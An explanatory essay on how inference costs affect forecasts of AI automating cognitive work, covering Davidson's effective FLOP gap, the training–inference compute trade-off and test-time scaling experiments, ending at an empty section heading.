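# Inference compute and the cost of automating the hardest tasks

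## The compute needed to automate every task, and the cost of running the model

Artificial intelligence (AI) uses computing power at two stages. To build a model, a developer runs one very large calculation, called training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a huge body of examples. Each later use of the model takes a much smaller calculation, called inference. Forecasts of how AI will spread through the economy have mostly focused on how much training computation a system needs before it can do a given share of paid work. Inference also matters, because a system that costs $5,000 each time it does a job would not replace a person who does it for $50.

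Training compute is the number of computing operations used to build a model, and the developer pays for them once. Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the number of operations used to run the finished model on a task. Someone pays for these on every attempt, meaning each run of a model on one task, whether or not it succeeds. The unit for both is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the research institute's database of notable models, gives training compute in FLOP.

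Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and a model runs its calculation again for each token it writes. The cost of inference therefore grows with the size of the model and the number of tokens, and developers usually charge by the token. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, an answer of 1,500 tokens costs 1.5 cents. The same model can use far more tokens on the same question. Reasoning models write out long stretches of working before they answer, and developers often provide a setting called reasoning effort that controls how much working the model does. A user can also have the model try a problem hundreds of times and keep the best result, or let it work for hours with a computer's tools. An attempt that uses 3 million tokens costs $30 at the same price. A model therefore has a range of possible costs per task, and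 its success rate may change across that range. A test-time scaling curve plots the success rate of one fixed model against the inference compute used per task.

### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023) estimated how much more training it would take to get from an AI system that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to one that can do practically all of them, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). His study, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, was written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. He defines a cognitive task as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so working out why a pipe leaks counts, but the physical labour of mending it does not.

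The percentages weight each task by its share of all the money people earned in 2020. Davidson roughly estimates that the world produces about $100 trillion a year and that about half of that goes to labour, so 20% of tasks corresponds to about $10 trillion a year and the other 80% to about $40 trillion. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. But at 5%, one or two easily automated tasks such as driving could make up the whole share, and by 50%, AI might already have transformed the economy.

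Researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same result with fewer operations, so Davidson compares systems from different years by their effective compute. This is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. His baseline is the algorithms of 2020, so if later algorithms need only a tenth of the operations, each FLOP counts as ten effective FLOP. A developer can raise the effective compute of a training run by improving the software, buying chips that do more FLOP per dollar, or spending more money, and the gains multiply.

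Davidson's best guess is that it would take 1e32 effective FLOP (a 1 followed by 32 zeros) to train AI that can do 20% of tasks, and 1e36 to train AI that can do them all. The ratio between the two, 10,000 or four orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten), is the effective FLOP gap. For scale, the largest training run known in 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3e24 FLOP and cost an estimated $10 million or so, according to the full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*. The 1e36 figure is based on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, known as Bio Anchors, which used comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much training a transformative AI would need. Her median was 1e35, and Davidson added a factor of ten because he thought AGI would be harder to build than transformative AI.

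The width of the gap largely determines how long the transition lasts. If effective compute in the largest training run grows by half an OOM a year, a gap of 4 OOMs takes eight years to cross. When Davidson accounts for AI speeding up AI research along the way, the transition takes about five years in his best-guess scenario, and the median across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs is about three years. The compute needed for AGI is the only input that affects these results more than the gap does.

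His evidence for the width of the gap is indirect, and he calls it weak. He judged that even a 300-fold scale-up of the best systems of 2022, to about 1e27 FLOP, would not be able to do 20% of tasks, which caps the gap at around 9 OOMs. Comparing language models gave an estimate of about 5, since GPT-3 took some 300 times the effective compute of GPT-2 and he guessed that two more jumps of that size would close the gap. Comparing brains gave about 2, since a brain 10% larger goes with roughly 5 extra IQ points, and a tenfold increase, extrapolated "heroically", with about 120. The gap would exceed 5 if some tasks need training in which the model thinks for months over each example, while others need only seconds. It would be narrower if automating half a job is already difficult, since AI that is barely good enough to take over part of the work may be nearly good enough to take over all of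 it. He settled on 4, with anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The brain comparisons are the easiest to doubt because they put intelligence on a single scale, whereas a pocket calculator multiplies better than any person but can do almost nothing else. The *Takeoff speeds report* also varies the estimate with the difficulty of AGI: 2 to 3 OOMs if 1e30 effective FLOP is enough, and 5 to 6 if it takes 1e38 or more.

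### Performing a task and automating it

These estimates all describe what it takes to build the system, while two similar-sounding definitions bring in what it takes to run it.

AI can "readily perform" a task, in Davidson's sense, if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI could do the task, and could finish this within a year if they made it a priority. This requires only one copy of the system. AI can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to run as many copies as it takes to replace everyone who does it. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes a hypothetical AI that can perform half of all cognitive tasks in a world with only enough chips to run one copy, where nearly everyone still has a job. Similarly, if people write a billion emails a day, AI has automated email only if it can write more than a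 billion of similar quality each day.

The effective FLOP gap concerns what AI can perform, while the headline forecast of about three years concerns what AI can automate. Davidson treats the two as nearly interchangeable because he thinks AI will be able to automate tasks soon after it can perform them. A footnote to the summary that Open Philanthropy published puts the difference at under a year in practice, because by the time anyone can train a system that can perform the tasks, there will be enough chips to run a vast number of copies.

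Cost could affect both whether AI can "readily perform" a task and whether the task counts as automated. If an AI needs $5,000 to solve a problem that a person solves for $50, no organisation would find it profitable to rearrange its work around the AI. On a strict reading, the AI then cannot "readily perform" the task, however good its answers are. Cost also enters the definition of automation, which a footnote describes as having enough compute to replace the workers "cheaply". Davidson does not discuss either implication. He lists cost among the weaknesses of measuring AI by its share of tasks, and replies that in his model AI does the tasks more cheaply than people do. The *Takeoff speeds report* explicitly states that the measure of what AI can perform leaves cost out.

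### A brain for $10 an hour

Davidson justifies the omission with a short calculation. When he wrote, an A100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, rented for about $1 an hour and did roughly 1e14 FLOP per second. A standard median estimate for the human brain is 1e15 FLOP per second, to the extent, he adds, that the idea means anything. Ten chips therefore match a brain for $10 an hour, well below professional pay in rich countries. Since he also expected computing to keep getting cheaper, the *Takeoff speeds report* concludes that once AI can do a task, it will do it for less than a person would charge.

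He has priced an hour of hardware. Turning that into the price of a task requires assuming that the AI needs about as much computation for the task as a human brain does. It may need less, and clearly does for plenty of routine writing. But suppose a problem takes an expert one hour, and the AI needs as much computation as a brain does in 500 hours. At $10 an hour, that costs $5,000. If the expert earns $100 an hour, the cost ratio, which is the AI's inference cost divided by what a human earns for the same task, is 50. The AI would break even with this expert if it used ten hours of brain-equivalent computation for each hour of her time, so it has some margin for using more computation than a brain, though not an enormous one.

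Davidson's other assumptions also make $10 look a little low. His best guess for running an AGI is 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, ten times the figure for the brain, which would cost $100 an hour at the same rent. Better algorithms and cheaper chips should arrive before AGI does and bring this down, perhaps a long way. But larger models would push the cost up. In his calculation from brain sizes, Davidson assumes that training compute grows with the square of model size. A developer who crossed a 4-OOM gap in training compute purely by building bigger would end up with a model 100 times as large and about 100 times as expensive to run per token. Nobody expects developers to cross the gap without better software, but the system at the end could well cost more per token than the one at the start. The square rule also doesn't cover how many tokens a hard task takes.

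Davidson acknowledges this problem in a footnote to the $10 figure in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Once AI adds trillions of dollars to the economy, heavy demand for AI chips could push their price back up, by an amount he had not worked out. The first AI able to do some valuable task may also be very expensive to run, with the price falling only afterwards. If so, he writes, it makes more sense to track when automating a task becomes profitable than when AI can first do it. This is a large concession, because it would change what the report's main measure ought to be. It matters more now, when a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, than it did in early 2023, when a chatbot typically answered straight away for a few cents at most.

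### Three kinds of hard task

When a model fails at a task on its ordinary settings, the effect of spending more on inference depends on the task.

Some tasks are out of reach because the model fails at any level of inference spending, and its test-time scaling curve stays flat near zero. For example, a model that cannot interpret X-rays will not learn to by thinking longer about one. Progress on such tasks requires a better model, which means more training compute, new algorithms or different data. In practice, "out of reach" means that the model failed at every budget researchers tried, so it might still succeed with a larger one.

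The model can do other tasks, but only at high cost, because it needs a lot of reasoning or many attempts. If one attempt costs $2 and succeeds one time in a thousand, and recognizing a success costs nothing, a solution costs $2,000 on average. A company whose own employee does the task for $200 would have no reason to switch to the model, but $2,000 would be a low price for solving an unsolved problem worth a million dollars.

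As soon as a model can do one of the remaining tasks, such as translating an ordinary letter, it does so for far less than a person would charge. Davidson's framework in effect assumes this of every task. He borrows a picture from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and AI is a rising flood. Each patch of ground is either dry or under water, so the picture leaves out tasks that AI can do only at high cost.

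Which group a task falls into depends on the model, the date, and how much people are paid to do the task. Spending $500 on inference is expensive compared with an hour of bookkeeping but trivial compared with a month of engineering. The usual measures of difficulty are not enough to classify a task. A time horizon, for instance, is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Two models with the same time horizon may have very different inference costs, so the people who measure it would also need to report what they spent.

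When a task is expensive to automate, AI can do it at some price before it can do it for less than the human wage. The delay until affordable is the time between those two dates. If the price falls by a constant factor each year and the wage stays the same, the delay in years is the logarithm of the initial ratio of price to wage, divided by the logarithm of that factor. A task that starts at 100 times the human wage takes two years to become affordable if its price falls tenfold a year, and a little over four if it falls threefold.

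AI would change the world even while it costs more than human workers on some tasks, because some buyers will pay far above the going wage. Davidson expects developers and governments to spend heavily on running AIs that speed up research on chips and software once AI's economic potential is clear. AI could therefore take over the hardest parts of AI research while it is still too expensive for the hardest parts of accountancy. High spending might even bring full capability sooner, since extra inference can partly substitute for training.

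The last and hardest tasks to automate, together with the extra compute they need, make up the tail. Whether Davidson was right to keep price in a footnote depends on what share of the tail, weighted by what people earn doing it, consists of tasks that AI can do only at high cost, and on how long those tasks stay expensive. If the share is small or the tasks stay expensive for only months, the footnote is enough. If the share is large and they stay expensive for years, then 1e36 effective FLOP marks the point at which AI can do everything at some price, and people would go on doing a good part of the work for some time after it.

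## Trading training compute for inference compute

Developers have some control over the price of an attempt. Within limits, a developer can reach a given standard on a task either by training a large model that answers quickly, or by training a smaller one and letting it reason at length, search through options or try again many times. A training run smaller than Davidson's 1e36 effective FLOP may therefore be enough if each attempt uses more inference compute.

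### Curves of equal performance

A model trained with more compute needs less inference compute to get the same score on a test. A chart can show this trade-off with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per task on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The combinations that score 70% form a line that slopes down from left to right, and the line for 80% lies further up and to the right.

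The slope of the line is the exchange rate. If cutting training compute to a tenth requires ten times the inference compute, the rate is one for one. If it requires a hundred times, the rate is two orders of magnitude of inference for one of training, and the line is steeper. The line bends at both ends, roughly into an L. On the left it turns almost straight up, because below a certain amount of training no amount of inference reaches the score. On the right it flattens, because the model has to produce at least one answer. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, calls the usable stretch in between the span of the exchange.

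At a one-for-one rate, cutting training compute by a factor of ten raises inference compute by a factor of ten, but training uses far more compute than a single run of the model. Villalobos and Atkinson put the training of GPT-3 at 3e23 FLOP, and running it once, which produces one token, at 3e11. Cutting the training compute to a tenth saves 2.7e23 FLOP. Work that used to take 3e11 FLOP then takes 3e12, so the extra inference cancels the saving after about 100 billion tokens. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day. A company with that much traffic would use up the saving in about a day, but the smaller training run would greatly reduce total compute for someone with one very hard problem to solve.

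The same Epoch AI article calculates the balance of training and inference that minimizes total cost. If a tenfold increase in training compute cuts inference compute tenfold, a developer using 1 zettaFLOP (1e21 FLOP) for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each and offer the same performance with 20 zettaFLOP rather than 101. If cutting training compute by 1% raises inference compute by c%, the cut saves money only while training costs more than c times as much as inference. Total cost is therefore lowest when training costs c times as much as inference, which means equal spending on the two when c is 1. A developer who expects many customers therefore has good reason to train well beyond the minimum to reduce the cost of each answer.

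### Estimates of the exchange rate

The cleanest measurement of this tradeoff comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect their own two sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 neural networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. The program searches through possible continuations before each move, and Jones varied the size of that search from 1 position to 512. On a 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let him cut search compute by a factor of about 15 (about 1.2 OOMs) without weakening the program, until the search was down to a single position.

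Jones had expected compute at playing time to be much "cheaper" than training compute, so the near-equal rate surprised him. His explanation is that a search needs to find a good move in only one position, whereas training must improve play across all the positions the program might meet. This is also why the two kinds of compute can substitute for each other even though the amounts differ greatly.

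Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended his experiment and found that the exchange rate between training and search compute depends on how well the programs play. For weak programs, replacing 1 OOM of training took slightly more than 1.6 OOMs of search. For strong ones, replacing 1.6 OOMs of training took 1.1 OOMs of search. Near perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, because even larger networks needed search to reach that level.

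For language models, Davidson's example is an OpenAI experiment on school mathematics. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, collected 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, which a bright middle-school student should be able to solve. GPT-3 did badly even after further training on these problems. A naive extrapolation suggested that a model would need 1e16 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to solve 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3. The researchers therefore trained a second model, called a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

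The experiment implies a better exchange rate than Jones's. Writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter model and reading them all with a verifier of the same size takes roughly seven times the compute of writing one solution with the 175-billion-parameter model. If both models were trained on the same amount of text, the smaller one needed about a thirtieth of the training compute, so about 0.8 OOMs of extra inference saved 1.5 OOMs of training. The comparison favors the small model, though, because the large one wrote only one solution per problem.

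Villalobos and Atkinson compiled results like these for several techniques. Some reduce training compute but increase inference compute, and others do the reverse. The table gives the largest tradeoff they found for each technique.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Train a smaller model on more text | 1.2 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| Remove the least important parameters after training, then retrain | about 1 OOM | about 1 OOM |
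| Search before each move in a game | 1.6 OOMs | 1.6 OOMs |
| Generate many answers when only a few can be checked | 1 OOM | 1.45 OOMs |
| Generate many answers when all can be checked cheaply | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs |

As a rule of thumb, they estimate that each technique saves around one order of magnitude of either training or inference compute but requires somewhat more than one additional order of magnitude of the other. Combining techniques saves less than the sum of the rows because many techniques work in the same way. They expect combinations to save at most two to three orders of magnitude on ordinary tasks.

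The last row is an outlier, based on AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote programs for coding competitions. When an automatic test can check every program, a developer can keep generating them until one passes, and Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that up to 6 extra OOMs of inference would still be useful. But that estimate extends their fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and they say they have low confidence in it. They also found that the success rate of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, levelled off after a certain number of samples even when every answer counted.

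They could not fit a curve to chain of thought, in which a model writes out its working, because there was too little data. Reasoning models, which depend on chain of thought, only appeared in late 2024. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the trade-off between training and inference compute again in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, using results from more recent models, including reasoning models. The post came out of a fellowship with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 1e24 FLOP. If inference compute can replace training compute, developers could get around such a limit.

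Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by their estimated training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 1e25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 1e24 needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude, though the post gives the difference as 1.4. The corrected figure is almost the same as Jones's for Hex.

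The match is probably partly luck. Each group covers half an OOM of training compute, so two models from groups nominally ten times apart could differ by 3 to 30 times, and the training figures for most commercial models are estimates. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, as the post acknowledges. By Davidson's square rule for model size, a token from the larger model takes about three times as much compute. Fourteen times as many tokens from the smaller model would then take only about 4.5 times the compute, or 0.7 OOMs more. All the estimates so far are within about a factor of two of a one-for-one trade, and they can't support more precision than that.

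A comparison of two models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, is more informative about hard tasks. The larger took about nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, an easier test of how well a model handles customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. These results suggest that inference becomes a worse substitute for training as tasks get harder, although the post concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks. The smaller model can catch up by thinking longer only if it gains from the extra tokens, and on the hardest tests the larger model gained most of the benefit. The evidence is thin, because each rate of gain comes from only two settings of reasoning effort.

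### Davidson's use of the exchange

Davidson's forecast lets developers trade training compute for inference compute. In his illustration, a developer does a training run ten times smaller than AGI needs and compensates by giving the model a hundred times as long to think. He expects there to be plenty of compute for this, because he calculates that by the time anyone can do a 1e36 FLOP training run, the world could run about 10 trillion AGIs. At 1e16 FLOP per second each, they would use 1e29 FLOP per second, enough to complete the training run in about four months. Only tens of thousands of people work on the software of the most advanced AI systems, so AI could take over their work with a tiny fraction of that capacity. He thinks the trade could reduce the training compute needed for full automation by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including it in his model brings full automation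 forward by about five years.

This saving depends heavily on the exchange rate, because a developer doing a smaller run probably also has fewer chips to run the model on afterwards. In a footnote to his summary, Davidson considers a 1e34 run followed by enough compute for 100 billion AGIs, which he guesses might do the work of 1 billion. He saves 2 OOMs of training and loses 2 OOMs of output, so one OOM of inference replaces one of training. In his other illustration, replacing one OOM of training takes two of inference, and at that rate the same chips would do the work of only 10 million AGIs. Epoch AI derives the general relation in an analysis of why AI benefits from scale. If running twice as many copies doubles the output, then output is proportional to inference compute multiplied by training compute to the power c, where c is the number of OOMs of inference that replace one of training.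 With c at 1, cutting both kinds of compute by 100 cuts output by 10,000, which takes Davidson's 10 trillion AGIs down to his 1 billion.

At the top of his range, a 1e33 run with a tenth as many chips again would do the work of 10 million people at an exchange rate of one for one, and of 10,000 at two for one. Even 10,000 tireless experts could speed up AI research a good deal, but they could not replace a few billion workers. So a saving of 3 OOMs is plausible for automating research, but automating the whole economy that early would need many more chips than the training run used, or a much better exchange rate than anyone has measured on ordinary tasks.

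### First possible and affordable

Trading training compute for inference compute makes hard tasks possible sooner, but more expensive when they first become possible. People who use this trade to argue for shorter timelines tend to emphasise the earlier date, while people who doubt that AI will replace workers soon tend to emphasise the cost. Both can be right, because AI may be able to do a task before it can do it more cheaply than a worker.

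Customers share the cost of training but not the cost of inference. A training run that costs $1 billion adds 10 cents per task if the model does 10 billion tasks, and less if it does more. An extra $75 of inference per task costs each customer $75 per task, however many customers there are.

Suppose a 1e30 training run would produce a model that does a certain task for $5. A model from a 1e29 run could also do the task, but it would need 1.2 OOMs more inference, which brings the cost to about $80. A person charges $50. If the largest training run grows by half an OOM a year, the smaller model arrives two years before the larger one, and anyone willing to pay $80 can automate the task from then on. Automation becomes cheaper than hiring a person two years later, when the larger model arrives, or sooner if computing gets cheaper in the meantime.

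In this example, trading training compute for inference compute makes the task possible two years earlier and affordable no later than it would otherwise have been. Without the trade, the task would have become possible and affordable on the same day, two years later. Anyone willing to pay the higher price benefits from the earlier access. A forecaster would be wrong to combine the early date from the small training run with the low price from the large one.

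Davidson's reasoning is open to this mistake. His AGI would cost $100 an hour to run, which rises to $10,000 with a hundred times as much thinking. A model with a tenth of the training compute might be a third of the size, which would lower the cost to about $3,000 an hour, still far more than almost anyone earns. And if trading training compute for inference compute brings full automation forward by five years, better algorithms and cheaper chips will have had five fewer years to lower these costs.

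Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell models designed to be cheap to run, while stronger versions that used more inference "won't be available at scale". Companies have since sold stronger versions to the public as reasoning models with adjustable effort, though customers pay for every extra token. Like Davidson, they thought a developer might use the expensive versions to speed up its own AI research.

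The example with the $5 task assumed that a larger model would eventually do the task with little inference, but this need not happen. In Hex, programs needed search to play almost perfectly, however large Villalobos and Atkinson made the network. Epoch AI makes a similar point about total spending, and warns that the known ways of saving inference compute could "run out of steam". If the hardest cognitive tasks are like perfect Hex, more training will reduce the price of an attempt only up to a point. After that, the task will become affordable only when computing gets cheap enough.

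### Where the exchange fails

More inference can raise a model's chance of success only if that chance is already above zero. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 5,000 give more than 99%.

The chance of success may be effectively zero when a task depends on something the model never learned. Villalobos and Atkinson exclude tasks that need specific facts or very concrete skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Ruiloba Portilla cites Huang and colleagues, who found that models below a critical size cannot learn the rare and complex tasks in their training data, however much data they see, because the common tasks use up their capacity. If the last tasks to be automated are of this kind, a small model will not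 be able to do them by thinking for longer. This may also be why, in every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, average scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens.

The exchange also fails when nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In the school mathematics experiment, results improved up to 400 solutions and then got worse. Cobbe and colleagues think this is because a large enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They also found that a large model with a small verifier did much better than a small model with a large verifier, and suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly crude signs of quality instead of checking the reasoning.

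Hard tasks need more reliable checking than easy ones. If a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, and half of a model's answers are correct, about 99% of the accepted answers will be correct. If only one answer in a thousand is correct, the checker will accept about 100 correct answers and 999 wrong ones out of 100,000, so only 9% of the accepted answers will be correct. Generating more answers does not improve that percentage. To raise it above 90% at the same success rate, the checker would have to accept fewer than about one in 9,000 wrong answers.

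Formal mathematical proofs and programs with automatic tests can meet that standard. Villalobos and Atkinson expect few economically important tasks to be so easy to check, but name hacking and chip design as possible exceptions. In legal strategy or medical judgement, the result may take years to appear and may still be ambiguous, so even if a model's first attempt were the best answer, nobody would know to choose it.

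## Experiments that vary inference compute on the same problems

Many of the exchange rates between training and inference compute came from comparing models that also differ in their data and algorithms. Running one finished model on the same problems repeatedly, and changing only how much compute it can use on each, isolates the effect of inference compute more cleanly. This produces a test-time scaling curve. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists samples, reasoning steps and tool calls among the budgets that can vary.

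### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to run the model on the same problem again. With a reliable checker, N independent attempts solve it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of success on each attempt.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts until the first success is 1/p. If E is that number, the user always makes at least one attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p and leaves them where they started. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

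Real sets of tasks include both easy and hard ones. The table shows how many of 100 tasks, divided into four groups, a model would be expected to solve if it could make up to N attempts at each, at $1 an attempt. The results are rounded to the nearest whole task.

| Tasks | Chance per attempt | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 | Expected cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
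| 50 | 0.5 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | $2 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 30 | $20 |
| 15 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 15 | $1,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no finite sum |
| All 100 | | 27 | 62 | 81 | 89 | 95 | |

The hardest 20 tasks account for most of the cost, though the bottom row looks like steady progress with diminishing returns. If the user stops working on a task once it is solved and gives up after 1,000 attempts, the 80 easier tasks cost about $700 in total. The other 20 cost about $14,500, or 95% of the money, and nine of them are solved. Raising the limit to 10,000 attempts solves five or six more tasks and raises the total cost from about $15,000 to about $66,000, of which $50,000 goes to the five impossible tasks.

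The user can't avoid this waste in advance, because a task with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success looks the same as an impossible one until an attempt succeeds. Of the ten or eleven tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts, about half are impossible, and the rest are solvable but have failed every time by chance. A better model that raises the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.05 cuts the expected cost from $1,000 to $20, even if the price of an attempt stays the same.

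### Sampling and search in 2024

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models generate up to 10,000 independent answers to each problem in sets of school mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. The models also made up to 250 attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports from open-source software. The researchers mainly measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt was correct.

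Coverage rose smoothly with more attempts in nearly every case. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, fixed 15.9% of the SWE-bench Lite bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of competition problems. The exception was programming contests, where no Pythia model solved a single problem in 10,000 attempts. The researchers suspect this is because Pythia saw less code in training. Its chance of solving one of those problems on a given attempt was either zero or too small for 10,000 attempts to detect.

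The prices in the study allow a rough estimate of the cost of fixing the harder bugs. An attempt with the DeepSeek model cost 0.72 cents. Five attempts at each of the 300 bugs cost $10.80 in total and fixed about 89 of them, at 12 cents each. Increasing this to 250 attempts per bug would cost about $530 more and fix another 79, at nearly $7 each. Each later fix would cost about 55 times as much as an earlier one, though $7 is still very little to pay for fixing a bug.

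Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how best to use a fixed inference budget. They sorted 500 competition mathematics problems into five equal groups by how often a version of Google's PaLM 2 model got them right in 2,048 tries. They then compared three ways for the model to use budgets of up to 256 answers per problem: writing many answers independently, revising one answer repeatedly, and searching step by step with a verifier that scored each line of working.

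The model did best on easy problems by revising its own answer, and on harder ones by mixing revisions with new attempts. Choosing the method by difficulty matched plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the compute, such as 64 answers instead of 256. The researchers did not count the compute used to estimate each problem's difficulty, which took 2,048 answers, eight times as many as in their largest test. They note that these answers could also be used in the search for a solution.

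On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress at any budget. Snell and colleagues also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, using the same total compute for both. Extra inference was often the better use of compute on easy and intermediate problems, and extra training was better on the most challenging ones. The comparison of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models showed the same pattern, but this experiment was more carefully designed. However, the hardest fifth is defined relative to the model, so it would contain different problems for a better model. The budget of 256 was also much smaller than the 10,000 that Brown and colleagues allowed, so some of those problems may have been solvable with more compute.

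### Why the pooled curve has a long tail

Brown and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the share of problems solved followed a power law. It fell in proportion to k^−b, where k is the number of attempts and b is a constant that depends on the model and the problems. Once most of the problems are solved, this logarithm is roughly the share still unsolved. But the chance of failing any single problem on all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and this falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law.

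Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the puzzle in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using Brown's data for the Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, they confirmed that the failure rate on each problem falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The power law appears only when they average over problems, because a few problems have extremely small chances of success and make up a growing share of the remaining failures as the easier problems are solved. They proved that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of problems with success chance p is proportional to p^(b − 1) near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it is.

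In the simplest case, p, the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The share unsolved after k attempts is then the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1), so b is 1 and halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts. If b is 0.5, there are more very hard problems and halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts.

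When b is 0.5, raising the limit on attempts by a factor of 100 cuts the unsolved share by 90% and raises average spending per task tenfold. Whenever b is 1 or less, average spending grows without bound as the limit rises, so the expected cost of solving every task is infinite, even if each task has some chance of success and therefore a finite expected cost. A user would always do better to give up at some point and hand the remaining tasks to a person or wait for a better model.

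To avoid running all those attempts, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed estimating b from the spread of success rates across problems. On artificial data where b was known, their method's relative error was about a tenth of the standard method's, which they say is equivalent to saving two to four orders of magnitude of inference compute. But the method still extrapolates to problems the model has never solved. No study here measured b for a representative sample of paid work, and it can't be inferred from a set of 128 mathematics problems.

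### Longer reasoning on a single answer

When a reasoning model uses extra compute on a single answer, the formula for independent attempts doesn't apply, and the scaling curve depends on whether the additional reasoning improves the answer.

The first increases in inference compute usually raise accuracy the most, and later increases add less. *s1* (2025) varied the number of reasoning tokens on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, and accuracy reached 57% at about 7,300 tokens. With more tokens, accuracy eventually levelled off or the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle. A dataset from Epoch AI includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet at four reasoning settings. On the graduate science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 66% without extended reasoning and 77% with a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens. Limits of 32,000 and 64,000 also gave 77%, although the longest runs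 took nearly 13 times as long as runs without reasoning. On hard competition mathematics, scores kept rising across the same four settings, from 68% to 86%, 90% and 91%, so a plateau on one test does not mean that the model has stopped benefiting on others.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared strategies for using extra compute on eight open models and four sets of reasoning problems, generating more than 30 billion tokens. No strategy was best in every case, but the best result for a given type of model rose steadily with more compute. This second finding is fairly weak, because someone who can pick the best strategy after the fact will rarely do worse with more compute.

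More reasoning can also make answers worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used tasks built to find out when this happens. In one, the question mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are, which is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but dropped to between 85% and 90% with long reasoning. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1 fell from 70% to 30%. In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

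Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning either by setting a budget for the model or by letting it reason freely five times and ranking the answers from shortest to longest. The fall from 70% to 30% appeared with the ranking but not with the set budget. Ranking is the weaker design because a model may write at length after it has already gone wrong. Claude Opus 4 declined under both methods, so longer reasoning does cause some of the harm. It did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. The researchers searched for failures and found them on purpose-built tasks, so their results show that longer reasoning can lower accuracy, but not how often it does in ordinary work.

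### Larger token budgets for agents

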